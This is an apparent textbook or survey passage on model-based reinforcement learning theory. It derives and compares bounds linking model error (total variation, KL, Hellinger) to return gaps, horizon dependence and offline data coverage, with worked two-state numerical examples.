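|(P − Q)V_Q| ≤ TV(P, Q) · (max V_Q − min V_Q)

Total variation does not account for which next states the model confuses. If a model always predicts that a robot will be on the left side of a corridor when it will be on the right, the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is 1. But if both sides have the same value, this error does not affect the predicted return.

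The third step replaces the range of V_Q by its largest possible size, R/(1 − g). A policy that earns similar rewards everywhere has a much smaller range, and the bound no longer benefits from that. After this step the gap is at most

g·R/(1 − g)² · average over d_P^pi of TV( P(·|s, a), Q(·|s, a) )

Pinsker's inequality then bounds each total variation by √(KL/2). As the earlier examples showed, this can be nearly exact or far too large.

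The last step uses Jensen's inequality to move the average inside the square root, so the bound ignores how the error is spread over state-action pairs. With a KL loss of 0.01 nats, the bound uses 0.071 for the average of √(KL/2). That is correct if the error is the same at every pair, but the average is only 0.0071 if all the error is at one pair in a hundred.

The result links the training loss to the return:

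|J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi)| ≤ g·R/(1 − g)² · √( L_d(Q) / 2 ), with d = d_P^pi

In this bound, the KL loss must be averaged over the occupancy of pi in the real environment. If the data come from other policies, the bound needs an extra factor, which can be very large.

For the two-state example at g = 0.99, the equality and the bounds compare as follows.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True return | 100 |
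| Return in the model | 50.25 |
| Gap, and the value of the equality | 49.75 |
| Bound with total variation and the actual range of V_Q | 49.75 |
| Bound with total variation and the largest possible range | 99 |
| Bound with the KL loss | about 702 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, every return lies between 0 and 100, so no gap can exceed 100. The KL bound of 702 is therefore uninformative, even though the KL loss is only 0.01005 nats. The loss would have to be below about 0.0002 nats for the bound to fall below 100. The total variation bound of 99 is barely informative. In this example, its slack comes entirely from the third step, which allows V_Q a range of 100 when it actually runs from 0 to 50.25. Pinsker's inequality then multiplies the bound by about seven. Jensen's inequality adds no slack here because the real agent never leaves A. Lobel and Parr prove a sharper bound that is exact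 for this example.

Published versions of the KL bound differ in their constants. The model-error term in Luo and colleagues' bound is twice the one above. The factor of 2 appears if the second step uses the L1 distance times the largest value instead of the total variation times the range, because the L1 distance is twice the total variation and the values all have the same sign. Jiang's bound has the same factor and also rounds g up to 1. Luo and colleagues also add a term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data.

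The chain of bounds can also start from a sample size. In the earlier example, with a million candidate kernels and 10,000 independent transitions, the Hellinger guarantee limits the average total variation to 0.058 with 95 per cent probability. If those transitions came from the policy's own occupancy and g = 0.9, the error in the predicted return is at most 90 · 0.058 = 5.2. This is a weak guarantee for a fairly easy problem, since the largest possible return is 10. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.52 would take a million transitions.

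### The mirror form

Nothing in the identity requires the run to take place in the real environment. Let the policy run in the model instead, and let f be its value function V_P in the real one. The same steps now give

J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi) = g/(1 − g) · average over d_Q^pi of (P − Q)V_P(s, a)

The occupancy now comes from the learned model and the value function from the true transition kernel, the reverse of the previous equality. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* prove this form and treat it as a second version of the performance-difference lemma, in which the environment changes instead of the policy.

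In the two-state example, the simulated agent spends 50.25 per cent of its discounted time in A. The true value of A is 100, so predicting a 1 per cent chance of leaving lowers the expected value of the next state by 1. The gap in return is 99 · 0.5025 · 1 = 49.75, as before. Even the total variation bound is exact here if the average uses the model's occupancy, because the values now span the full range from 0 to 100.

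If the total variation is below some limit at every state-action pair, both forms give the same bound, whichever occupancy appears in the formula. *Approximate Planning* uses a uniform limit of this sort. Luo and colleagues object that such a limit is hard to achieve or check in practice. With an average loss, the choice of occupancy matters a great deal.

The mirror form uses simulated states, which an agent can generate in any quantity, but the error is hard to measure at those states. The KL divergence that naturally fits simulated runs is KL(Q || P), with the model first. When the probability of a whole simulated run under the model is divided by its probability under the real environment, the policy's action probabilities cancel. The expected log of this ratio is the expected sum of KL(Q || P) over the state-action pairs along the run. For real runs, the same calculation gives the expected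 sum of KL(P || Q), the divergence in the KL loss.

Training on recorded transitions cannot minimise KL(Q || P) directly, because this divergence depends on the unknown ln P at next states sampled from the model. In the two-state example it is also infinite, because the model assigns positive probability to an impossible transition.

Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the KL divergence in either order. One could therefore keep KL(P || Q) and average it over the simulated occupancy. This would allow training by maximum likelihood again, but the experimenter would have to start the real environment in states from the model's rollouts. That is possible if the environment is a simulator that can start in any state. A physical robot may be unable to reach some of those states, and others may be impossible in the real world.

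### Choosing a policy in the model

So far the policy has been fixed. In practice an agent uses the model to find a good policy, and the question is how much worse that policy is than the best one. Let pi_best be the best policy in the real environment and pi_Q the policy that planning in the model returns. The regret is the difference between their true returns. Adding and subtracting their returns in the model splits it into

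J_P(pi_best) − J_P(pi_Q) = ( J_P(pi_best) − J_Q(pi_best) ) + ( J_Q(pi_best) − J_Q(pi_Q) ) + ( J_Q(pi_Q) − J_P(pi_Q) )

If pi_Q is optimal in the model, the middle term is zero or negative, because no policy does better in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the regret is then at most the gap for the best policy plus the gap for the chosen one. If planning is approximate, the bound also includes the amount by which pi_Q falls short of the model's optimum, which *Approximate Planning* keeps as a separate error.

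The model does harm when it undervalues the best policy or overvalues the chosen one. Errors in the opposite directions lower the sum. Planning tends to overvalue the chosen policy because it picks the policy with the highest predicted return, and a prediction can be high because the model is wrong in that policy's favour.

Suppose the agent in state A now has two actions, "hold" and "rest", which both earn a reward of 1. Holding always keeps the agent in A, but the model predicts a 1 per cent chance of falling to B. Resting has a 2 per cent chance of a fall to B, but the model predicts only 0.5 per cent.

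| Policy | True return | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 100 | 50.25 |
| Always rest | 33.56 | 66.89 |

The planner chooses to rest and loses 66.44 of return. The model undervalues holding by 49.75 and overvalues resting by 33.33, so the two-gap bound is their sum, 83.08. The bound exceeds the regret by 16.64, the amount by which the model's predicted return for resting exceeds that for holding. The KL divergence is only 0.010 nats for holding and 0.013 for resting, yet the agent loses two thirds of the achievable return.

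Applying the earlier result to each policy bounds the two gaps in terms of the KL loss. For the bound to be small, the loss must be small under the real-environment occupancies of both pi_best and pi_Q. Neither occupancy is available when training starts, because the agent doesn't know pi_best and finds pi_Q only after fitting the model.

### Advantage in the model

Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, find two problems with the two-gap argument. First, finding the optimal policy in each new model can take a great deal of computation, which may grow exponentially with the horizon. Second, the gap for pi_best depends on the value function of pi_best in the model, which the agent can't compute because it doesn't know pi_best. Earlier methods avoid this problem by bounding the gap by the prediction error times the largest possible value, which motivates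 a maximum-likelihood loss.

They propose a different decomposition, which they call performance difference via advantage in model. It follows from the same identity. Let V be the value function of pi_Q in the model and use it as f for both policies, each running in the real environment. The term r + g · PV − V then splits into the advantage of the action in the model, A(s, a) = r + g · QV − V, and the model error, g · (P − Q)V. For pi_Q itself the advantage averages to zero. Subtracting one policy's return from the other's gives

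J_P(pi_best) − J_P(pi_Q) = 1/(1 − g) · average over pi_best of A
+ g/(1 − g) · ( average over pi_best of (P − Q)V − average over pi_Q of (P − Q)V )

All the averages use occupancies in the real environment. Vemula and colleagues minimise costs instead, which reverses the signs. In the two-action example, V is 66.89 in A. Holding has an advantage of −0.33 in the model, which contributes −33.11. The model error adds 66.22 for holding and 33.33 for resting. These three terms sum to 66.44, the true regret.

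Only one value function appears, and the agent can compute it by evaluating its own policy in its own model. The policy step also becomes easier because the policy no longer has to be optimal in the model. It is enough that, in the model, no action has a large advantage over the policy, on average, at the states the best policy visits in the real environment. Since those states are unknown, the method needs an exploration distribution that covers them, perhaps from an expert's demonstrations or a desired trajectory. The computation needed to find such a policy grows only polynomially with the horizon.

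Vemula and colleagues turn the decomposition into two algorithms. LAMPS (lazy model-based policy search) still fits the model by maximum likelihood and changes only the policy step. Its regret bound still contains the square root of a KL error, multiplied by the largest expected cost of the agent's own policy in the model. The corresponding bound for Ross and Bagnell's earlier method also depends on the expert's largest cost in the model, which training does not reduce. In the worst case both costs reach 1/(1 − g), and LAMPS loses its advantage. LAMPS also has the drawback that poor coverage by the exploration distribution increases the policy error as well as the model error.

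On a simulated helicopter that has to follow a trajectory, LAMPS found a better policy than the method of Ross and Bagnell with full planning, using the same amount of real data and far fewer calls to the planning routine. The expert's policy did worse in the learned model than either learned policy, which fits the paper's explanation for the difference. One task is modest evidence, but it shows that the expert's value in the model can be a real weakness of the older bound.

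The other algorithm, LAMPS-MM, replaces the KL loss with one that fits the model so that the predicted next state has the same value, under the current V, as the observed one. The motivating example is a tree of decisions in which only the choice at the root matters. One candidate model is wrong only at the root, and the other is right only at the root. In the experiment, maximum likelihood selected the model that is wrong at the root, while LAMPS-MM eventually favored the one that is right there.

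In random environments, the value-matching loss of Vemula and colleagues can be lower for a wrong model than for the true kernel. The loss averages the absolute difference between the value of one observed next state and the model's expected value. Suppose the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The true kernel predicts an expected value of 90 and has an average loss of 18, while a model that always predicts the better state has a loss of 10. Their claim that the model error vanishes when the model class contains the true kernel therefore holds only if the value of the next state is not random. They also note that the loss is hard to use in large problems because it requires evaluating the policy in the model, and they tested it on problems where that evaluation can be exact.

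## How tight are the bounds, and how do they grow with the horizon?

In the two-state example with g = 0.99, the total variation bound was 99 and the KL bound was 702, while the true gap was 49.75. Better proofs remove much of this slack. They also help clear up confusion in the literature, where authors describe the growth of model error with the horizon as linear, quadratic or even geometric. The horizon here is the length of a run or, with discounting, the roughly 1/(1 − g) steps that matter to the return.

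### Counting misplaced probability only once

Let w be the largest total variation between P and Q at any state-action pair. The usual proof of the simulation lemma sets up a recursion. The value error at a state is at most the error from the next transition, g·w·R/(1 − g), plus g times the largest value error at any state. Solving for the largest error gives

|J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi)| ≤ g·w·R/(1 − g)²

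This recursion adds another w of misplaced probability at every step. With w = 0.01, the total reaches 1 after 100 steps and keeps growing, even though no more than 1 can be misplaced. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much probability the two environments still share.

The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus their total variation. If pi runs from the same state in both environments, the overlap of the two state distributions starts at 1. Within the overlap, both agents are in the same state with the same probability, and from any state the next-state distributions under the two kernels overlap by at least 1 − w. Each step therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − w of the overlap, so at least (1 − w)^k is left after k steps. The total variation between the state distributions is then at most 1 − (1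 − w)^k, which never exceeds 1, whereas the older argument gives a bound of k·w, which can.

Outside the overlap, the worst case is that one agent earns R at every step and the other earns nothing. Summing R · g^k · (1 − (1 − w)^k) over all steps gives

|J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi)| ≤ R/(1 − g) − R/(1 − g(1 − w))

In the two-state example, the right-hand side is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75, which equals the true gap. The same construction reaches the bound for every g and w, so no smaller bound that depends only on g, w and R can hold.

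The last term is the return of an agent that earns R at every step under the discount factor g(1 − w). In the worst case, a model error therefore acts like heavier discounting. Discounting by g is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − g after each step, and the model error adds a chance w per step of falling into a worthless state. In the example, the discount factor drops from 0.99 to 0.9801 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

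| Largest total variation w | Older bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

(All three rows use g = 0.99 and R = 1, so the largest possible return is 100.)

The older bound is the first-order approximation to the new one, which makes it the best bound that is linear in w. It becomes loose once w is about as large as 1 − g, and in long-horizon problems even very small errors are that large. The new bound is also tighter for reward errors, because a wrong reward matters only while the two runs still overlap. If the model's rewards are also off by up to 0.1 in the example, the older bound gives 10 + 99 = 109, and Lobel and Parr's gives 54.8. They also prove a version without discounting. Over 100 steps with w = 0.01, it gives a largest gap of 36.6, compared with 49.5 from the older argument.

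### Why an average error is worse than a uniform one

Lobel and Parr's bound requires a limit on the error at every state-action pair, but the KL loss limits only the average error. When only the average is limited, the older bound can already be exact.

Suppose an agent starts in a state S. In the real environment it moves to A and stays there. In the model it moves to A or B with probability one half each, and then stays. The reward is 1 everywhere except in B, where it is 0. With g = 0.99 the real return is 100 and the model's is 50.5. The agent spends 1 per cent of its discounted time in S, where the total variation is 0.5, so the average total variation over its occupancy is 0.005. With this average in place of w, the older bound gives 9,900 · 0.005 = 49.5, which equals the gap between the two returns. With the same substitution, Lobel and Parr's formula would give 33.1, which is smaller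 than the gap.

The difference comes from when the errors occur. A uniform limit on the error at each step forces errors to be spread over the rollout, and later errors do less harm because the model has already misplaced some of the probability. A limit on the average error allows one large error at the start, which affects every later step.

Dann and colleagues cite Lobel and Parr for the view that the bound's dependence on horizon and error is structurally tight, and infer that improvements must come from the training objective. The example with S supports their argument for total variation averaged over an occupancy. It does not establish the same for the KL loss, where a different proof gives a bound about ten times smaller at g = 0.99.

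### Linear or quadratic growth

Jiang writes the simulation lemma with the factor V_max/(1 − g), where V_max is the largest possible return, and says the error grows linearly with the horizon. Others write the same factor as R/(1 − g)² and call the growth quadratic. The two expressions are equal because V_max = R/(1 − g). The descriptions differ only in whether they count the growth of V_max with the horizon.

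With w = 0.001, doubling the horizon by raising g from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly quadruples the older bound, from 9.9 to 39.8 in units of reward. The largest possible return also doubles, from 100 to 200, so the bound as a share of that return only doubles, from 9.9 to 19.9 per cent. Which measure matters depends on the task. A robot that earns a reward for every second on its feet has a return that grows with the horizon, but a game that ends in a win or a loss has a return between 0 and 1 however long it lasts, so its bound grows linearly with the horizon.

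In their work on imitation learning, Foster and colleagues call rewards "sparse" when their total stays bounded and "dense" when each step's reward can be as large as 1. Each of their guarantees has one more power of the horizon in the dense case.

Jiang regards linear growth in the horizon as the best one can hope for in general from one-step transition data. Popular methods that learn values without a kernel often have quadratic growth when used to choose a policy. In theory, then, model-based methods are at least as good as these methods, but practitioners have the opposite impression because learned simulators are notorious for compounding errors.

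### Why simulated runs drift in practice

When a model generates a long run, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how this causes models that are accurate over one step to fail over long runs, and finds that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

Jiang's explanation is that the simulation lemma needs a small one-step error in total variation, which the usual practice of fitting a deterministic predictor by squared distance does not provide. In a deterministic environment, a prediction that is one millimetre off has the same total variation error as one on the wrong side of the room, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee even for a single step. Jiang cites experiments by Erik Talvitie in 2017, in which models trained on raw pixels readily generated configurations that the real system could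 never produce. A model with small total variation error would generate real observations most of the time.

Errors measured as distances accumulate by a different rule. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most b, and the learned transition function can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most c. The error after one more step is then at most b plus c times the old error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves that, for models with a learned latent state, the error stays bounded if c is below 1, grows at most linearly if c equals 1, and can grow geometrically if c is above 1. With b = 1 millimetre, the error after 50 steps is at most 10 millimetres for c = 0.9, 50 millimetres for c = 1 and about 1.2 metres for c = 1.1.

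Total variation has no counterpart to c > 1, because applying the same kernel to two distributions never increases the total variation distance between them. Two agents in the same state have the same next-state distribution, and two agents in different states are already at the maximum distance. Only new model errors can therefore increase the distance.

Distance-based training works when states that are close together have similar values. If the model's value function changes by at most M per unit of distance, a prediction error of b changes the next state's value by at most M·b, and the gap in return is at most g·M·b/(1 − g). Jiang considers this smoothness a plausible reason why distance losses succeed in many domains. Linear control with quadratic costs is the clearest case, because its value functions are quadratic in the state and minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing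 likelihood when the noise is Gaussian.

However, M can itself depend on the horizon. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the gap in return for deterministic environments with smooth dynamics, rewards and policies. A difference between two states also changes the policy's actions, so it can grow by a factor of up to c = F(1 + U) per step. Here F limits how much the true dynamics amplify differences in state and action, and U limits how much the policy amplifies differences in state. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − g·c) and holds only if g·c is below 1. At g = 0.99, this factor is 9.2 for c = 0.9 and 100 for c = 1, and the bound does not apply at c = 1.02.

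Conditions of this kind can be far too pessimistic, because they don't account for policies that correct errors. For example, if the next state is 1.1 times the current state plus the action, and the action is −0.3 times the state, then any difference between two runs shrinks to 0.8 of its size at every step. But F is 1.1 and U is 0.3, so c is 1.43, and the bound fails for every g of 0.7 or more.

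Jiang offers this as only one possible explanation. Even a model with the right kind of one-step error drifts. In the two-state example, a total variation of 0.01 at each step halved the return. With the wrong loss, the training curve also doesn't show how bad the drift will be.

### Treating a whole run as one outcome

The KL bound of 702 comes from applying Pinsker's inequality at every state-action pair and then adding the results over the horizon. It is better to add the divergences first and apply the inequality once, to whole trajectories. If the total return always lies between 0 and 1, the gap in expected return is at most the total variation between the real and simulated distributions over trajectories. By the chain rule used for the mirror form, the KL divergence between these two distributions, with the real one first, is the expected sum of the one-step divergences KL(P || Q)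 along a real trajectory. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) gives the simplest form, for a Markov chain that starts in its stationary distribution, which stays the same from step to step. The divergence over n transitions is then n times the average one-step divergence, plus the divergence between the starting distributions.

Pinsker's inequality then has to be applied only once. If a run has 100 steps with a divergence of 0.0001 nats each, applying the inequality to every step bounds the total variation by 0.0071 per step and 0.71 in total. Applying it once to the whole trajectory, which has a divergence of 0.01 nats, gives a bound of 0.071. This bound is smaller by a factor of 10, the square root of the number of steps, because the square root is taken of the sum instead of each term.

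A coin-toss example shows that the improvement is real. Suppose the real coin is fair and the model's coin comes up heads with probability 0.507. One toss has a KL divergence of about 0.0001 nats and a total variation of 0.007. Over 100 tosses, the total variation between the real and simulated sequences is about 0.056. The trajectory bound of 0.071 is close to this, while the step-by-step bound of 0.71 is more than ten times too large. The sequences remain hard to tell apart because random fluctuations over 100 tosses are much larger than the effect of the bias.

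In the two-state example, errors accumulate faster. Over 100 transitions the trajectory divergence is 1.005 nats, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by 0.71. The true total variation is the probability that the simulated agent has left A by then, 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63. Applying Pinsker's inequality at each step and summing the results would give a bound of 7.1.

If the total variation at each step is known directly, the sum over steps can be a tighter bound than the trajectory bound. In this example, the sum grows by 0.01 per transition and is smaller than the trajectory bound for runs of up to about 50 transitions. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the smallest of the sum, the trajectory bound and the trivial limit of 1 when it compares two versions of a language model, where each step adds a piece of text.

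The argument carries over to discounted returns. Let a run stop with probability 1 − g after each step. The return is the expected reward at the last state-action pair, divided by 1 − g, and a run contains g/(1 − g) transitions on average. The trajectory divergence is therefore g/(1 − g) times the KL loss over the policy's real occupancy d, and Pinsker's inequality gives

|J_P(pi) − J_Q(pi)| ≤ R/(1 − g) · √( g · L_d(Q) / (2(1 − g)) )

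For the two-state example, this bound is 70.5 instead of 702. It becomes informative once the loss falls below about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.0002 for the earlier bound. It also uses an average loss, so unlike Lobel and Parr's result, it applies directly to the quantity that training minimises.

Because the policy's action probabilities do not depend on the candidate kernel, the kernel that maximizes the likelihood of the individual transitions also maximizes the likelihood of the whole trajectories. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) applies the standard maximum-likelihood argument to a finite class of models, treating each trajectory as one outcome. For n independent runs of any length and N candidate kernels, the squared Hellinger distance between the real and fitted trajectory distributions is at most ln(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.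 With a million candidates, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the predicted return of the policy that collected the data is then within 0.058 of the truth, on a scale where the largest return is 1. If each run has 100 transitions, the data set holds a million transitions. A guarantee for a million independent transitions would limit the average total variation to 0.0058, which adds up over 100 steps to a bound of 0.58 on the return error.

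Foster and colleagues tested the analogous prediction for imitation learning, where maximum likelihood fits the action probabilities of an unknown policy. They trained imitators of an expert on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using runs of different lengths, and rescaled rewards so that the maximum return did not depend on length. As runs got longer, the gap between the expert's return and the imitators' stayed flat for the robot and fell slightly for the game. These results support the trajectory argument, but only indirectly for learned kernels.

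### Using the variance of the return

Trajectory bounds treat every simulated run that differs from a real one as a complete failure. They also ignore how much the return really varies. A sharper method goes back to single steps and compares the average value of the next state under P and Q. Wang and colleagues use a divergence called triangular discrimination:

D(p, q) = sum over x of ( p(x) − q(x) )² / ( p(x) + q(x) )

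It always lies between two and four times the squared Hellinger distance, so the maximum-likelihood guarantee limits it too. For a quantity x between 0 and 1, they use this inequality from earlier work on distributions of returns:

|average of x under p − average of x under q| ≤ 4 · √( Var_p(x) · D(p, q) ) + 5 · D(p, q)

Here x is the value of the next state, and p and q are its distributions under the true and learned kernels. When the variance is small, the square-root term is close to zero, so the difference in averages is of order D rather than √D.

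To prove the bound, let c be the average of x under p, and let W be the sum over x of (p(x) + q(x)) · (x − c)². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the averages of x under p and q differ by at most √(D · W). W is the variance of x under p plus the mean squared distance of x from c under q. The second term can exceed the first only as far as q differs from p, which D also limits, so W is at most 4 · Var_p(x) + D. The difference is therefore at most 2 · √(Var_p(x) · D) + D, with somewhat smaller constants than in the published version.

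In the two-state example, let A have value 1 and B value 0. The true next state is certain, so the variance is zero. The difference in averages is then at most D = 0.01005, almost exactly the true difference of 0.01. The usual route, which converts the Hellinger distance to total variation, gives a bound of 0.10. The first bound is tighter because, when the true outcome is certain, a model can get the average wrong only by giving probability to outcomes that never happen, and that kind of error takes little data to detect.

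The variance also removes the horizon. The expected one-step variances of the true value function along a run add up to the variance of the total return. If the return lies between 0 and 1, this sum is at most 1/4, whether the run has ten steps or ten thousand. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the square-root terms over the whole run add up to at most a constant times

√( variance of the return · total of D over the run )

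Suppose the squared Hellinger distances add up to 0.01 over 100 steps, spread evenly. Converting each distance to total variation and adding gives a bound of 1.41, which is useless. The variance-based bound, with the smaller constants, gives 0.24 in the worst case, 0.08 if the return has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.04 if the return is deterministic.

These figures do not account for the simulation lemma containing the model's value function, while the variances have a simple sum only for the true one. Wang and colleagues bound the variance of the difference between the two functions by a recursion over higher and higher powers of that difference, and show that the correction does not reintroduce a dependence on the horizon.

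For learning from K recorded runs, their bound on the shortfall from a comparison policy is of the order of

√( C · Var · ln(N/δ) / K ) + C · ln(N/δ) / K

where Var is the variance of the comparison policy's return and C measures how well the data cover that policy. The horizon does not appear, even as a logarithm. When the agent collects its own data as it learns, a logarithm of the horizon remains.

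If the true transitions are deterministic, the 1/K rate applies, even if the algorithm is not given this information in advance. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and 10,000 runs, and ignoring constants, the shortfall is about 0.002 in the deterministic case and about 0.02 with the largest possible variance. Halving the shortfall takes twice as many runs in the deterministic case and four times as many with the largest variance. For imitation learning, Foster and colleagues prove that such a dependence on the variance cannot be improved in general. Their bound also shrinks at the faster rate when the expert is deterministic.

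The result rests on three assumptions, and relaxing any of them lets the horizon back in:

- The kernel is the same at every step. If it could change from step to step, a class with N candidates per step would have N^H candidates for a run of H steps, and the logarithm would grow in proportion to H.
- The total reward of any run lies between 0 and 1. If every step can pay up to 1, the bound has to be multiplied by H, which is the linear growth in units of reward again.
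- The class contains the true kernel. Estimation error over a whole run shrinks as runs accumulate, but the error of a misspecified class recurs at every step. The single slip probability from earlier leaves a KL loss of 0.032 nats, which is 3.2 nats over 100 steps. Pinsker's bound on the trajectories is then above 1 however much data the agent collects.

Work since 2024 mostly extends this approach to new settings. *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) obtains nearly horizon-free, variance-dependent bounds in continuous time. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) builds on Wang and colleagues' lemmas to analyze agents that learn a model and imitate an expert. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the simulation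 lemma to policies that use the whole history and to models with wrong rewards. For finite sets of states and actions, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) bounds the one-step error at a visited state-action pair with terms that depend on the variance of the next state's value and the number of visits.

### An accurate return from an inaccurate kernel

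*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) applies the variance argument to a simple tabular method. The method draws the same number of next states from every state under a fixed policy, uses the observed frequencies as the kernel, and computes the policy's values in that model.

The analysis starts from the mirror form of the simulation lemma, which contains the true value function. That function is fixed before any data arrive, so the sampling errors in the frequencies largely cancel when the values of the next states are averaged. With rewards up to 1, bounding the variance at each state by its largest possible value gives a requirement of about 1/((1 − g)⁴·e²) samples per state for an accuracy of e. Adding up the variances along the run instead reduces this to 1/((1 − g)³·e²), which no method can beat by more than logarithmic factors. At g =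 0.99 and e = 1, the requirement falls from 100 million samples per state to 1 million, before constants and logarithms.

With S states, the number of samples needed to predict the return accurately grows in proportion to S, while the kernel has about S² entries, so the predicted return can be accurate long before the kernel is. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be any of 1,000 states, and the data contain 1,000 transitions from the current one. About 37 per cent of the possible next states never appear in the data, so the KL divergence from the true distribution to the observed frequencies is infinite. The total variation between them is about 0.37. But if values lie between 0 and 1, the estimated average value of the next state is typically off by no more than 0.016. This model predicts the return well, but no bound based on total variation or KL divergence could show that it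 does.

The cancellation depends on the errors being random. It does not help when a misspecified model is biased in the same direction at every state, or when a planner exploits the model's errors by choosing the policy that scores best in it. Chen and colleagues report that, in the tabular case, planning in a learned model still achieves the best possible dependence on the data, but the proof needs additional arguments because the chosen policy depends on the same samples as the learned kernel.

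## What goes wrong when the policy visits other states than the training data?

Every bound so far averages the model's error over d, the occupancy of the evaluated policy in the real environment. Training minimises the average over mu, the distribution the data came from. d and mu match when the evaluated policy also collected the data, but an agent usually builds a model to try out other policies.

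### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio c is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state-action pair more often than the data do:

c = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / mu(s, a)

Both distributions sum to one, so c is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the distributions are identical. If the policy visits a state-action pair that mu never produces, c is infinite.

One way to use the ratio is to apply it to the KL loss itself. No pair counts for more than c times as much under d as under mu, and the divergence is never negative, so

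L_d(Q) ≤ c · L_mu(Q)

Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities then limit the average total variation along the policy's real runs:

average over d of TV ≤ √( c · L_mu(Q) / 2 )

Ross and Bagnell apply the ratio to the total variation instead and bring in the KL loss afterwards:

average over d of TV ≤ c · average over mu of TV ≤ c · √( L_mu(Q) / 2 )

This second bound is larger by a factor of √c. Its first step can be exact, and the slack comes from applying Jensen's inequality under mu. The inequality is loosest when all the error is in a few rare state-action pairs, and the ratio then multiplies that slack.

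Either result can be plugged into the earlier bounds on return. With g = 0.99, the trajectory bound becomes informative once the KL loss under the policy's occupancy falls below about 0.02 nats. If c is 500, the loss on the data has to be below 0.00004 nats to guarantee a loss that low under the policy's occupancy.

Dann and colleagues state the same step for any divergence, using the largest ratio over a set of policies. They say the guarantee is void if the data do not include the states that an adversary would visit. Their occupancies sum to 1/(1 − g), so their coverage constant is larger than c by that factor.

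If the model class contains the true kernel, poor coverage weakens the error bound as a smaller sample would. For maximum likelihood, the bound on squared Hellinger error shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of transitions. Evaluating the model on the policy's occupancy instead of the training distribution multiplies that bound by c, the maximum ratio of the first distribution to the second. At c = 500, 10,000 training transitions therefore give no better guarantee than 20 transitions drawn from the policy's own occupancy.

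### A rare pair

Suppose a robot's data include a turn onto a ramp, a single state-action pair with probability 0.001 under mu. The turn always succeeds, but the model gives success a probability of only 0.37, so the KL divergence there is about 1 nat. The model is exact everywhere else, so the KL loss is about 0.001 nats, which looks excellent.

Suppose a policy spends half of its discounted time at the turn and splits the rest among states in the same proportions as the data. The model's KL loss under this policy is 0.5 nats, and the coverage ratio c is 500. The true average total variation along the policy's runs is 0.316. The bound is 0.5 with c inside the square root. With c outside, it is 11.2, which is vacuous because total variation cannot exceed 1.

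The largest ratio can be too pessimistic, because the policy may spend little time at the worst-covered pair. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality lets us replace c inside the root with the average of d/mu under the policy's occupancy. Here that average is about 250, which lowers the bound to 0.354. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, note that their guarantee also has a version with an averaged ratio.

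Their main coverage measure also depends on the model class. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate kernels, of the average squared total variation from the true kernel under d to the same average under mu. This ratio is never more than c. It equals c for the class of all possible tables, since a table can be wrong at only one state-action pair, but it can be far smaller for a restricted class. For example, suppose the agent slips with the same probability everywhere and each candidate has a single slip probability. A wrong candidate is then equally wrong at every pair, so the measure is 1, even for a policy that visits pairs the data never covered. Extrapolating to those pairs is safe only because the class contains the true kernel.

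A bound can also account for the mismatch by adding a term. The total variation between the true and learned kernels lies between 0 and 1, so its average under d exceeds its average under mu by at most the total variation between d and mu. In the ramp example, the additive bound is 0.52. It stays finite even when the data contain no samples from the turn, but it hardly tightens as the model improves. If the divergence at the turn fell to 0.01 nats, the additive bound would still be about 0.5, while the bound with c inside the root would fall to 0.05.

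In *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) prove a return bound with three additive terms. The first depends on the KL error on recorded transitions. The second depends on the distance between the recorded state-action pairs and those the policy visits inside the model, and the third on the distance between the state distributions of this policy and the data-collecting policy in the real environment. Luo and colleagues measure the mismatch by how far the policy's actions diverge from those of the data-collecting policy.

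### Fitting a model once and planning in it

Ross and Bagnell analyse the simplest procedure, which they call Batch. The experimenter draws state-action pairs from an exploration distribution mu, observes one next state for each, fits a model, and plans in it once. Let pi_Q be the resulting policy and pi' any policy to compare it with, and write c(pi) for the coverage ratio of pi in the real environment. Converted from costs to rewards and from L1 distance to total variation, their theorem is

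J_P(pi') − J_P(pi_Q) ≤ e + ( c(pi') + c(pi_Q) ) · g·R/(1 − g)² · average over mu of TV

Here e is the return of pi' minus the return of pi_Q, both measured in the model, so e is zero or less if planning was perfect. The KL version replaces the average total variation with √(L_mu(Q)/2). The proof uses the earlier two-gap argument, with each policy's gap multiplied by that policy's own ratio.

Ross and Bagnell call the theorem tight because they can construct examples where it holds with equality, but this applies only to the total variation version. The KL version puts both ratios outside the square root, so it can be improved by changing the state distribution in the KL loss before taking the root.

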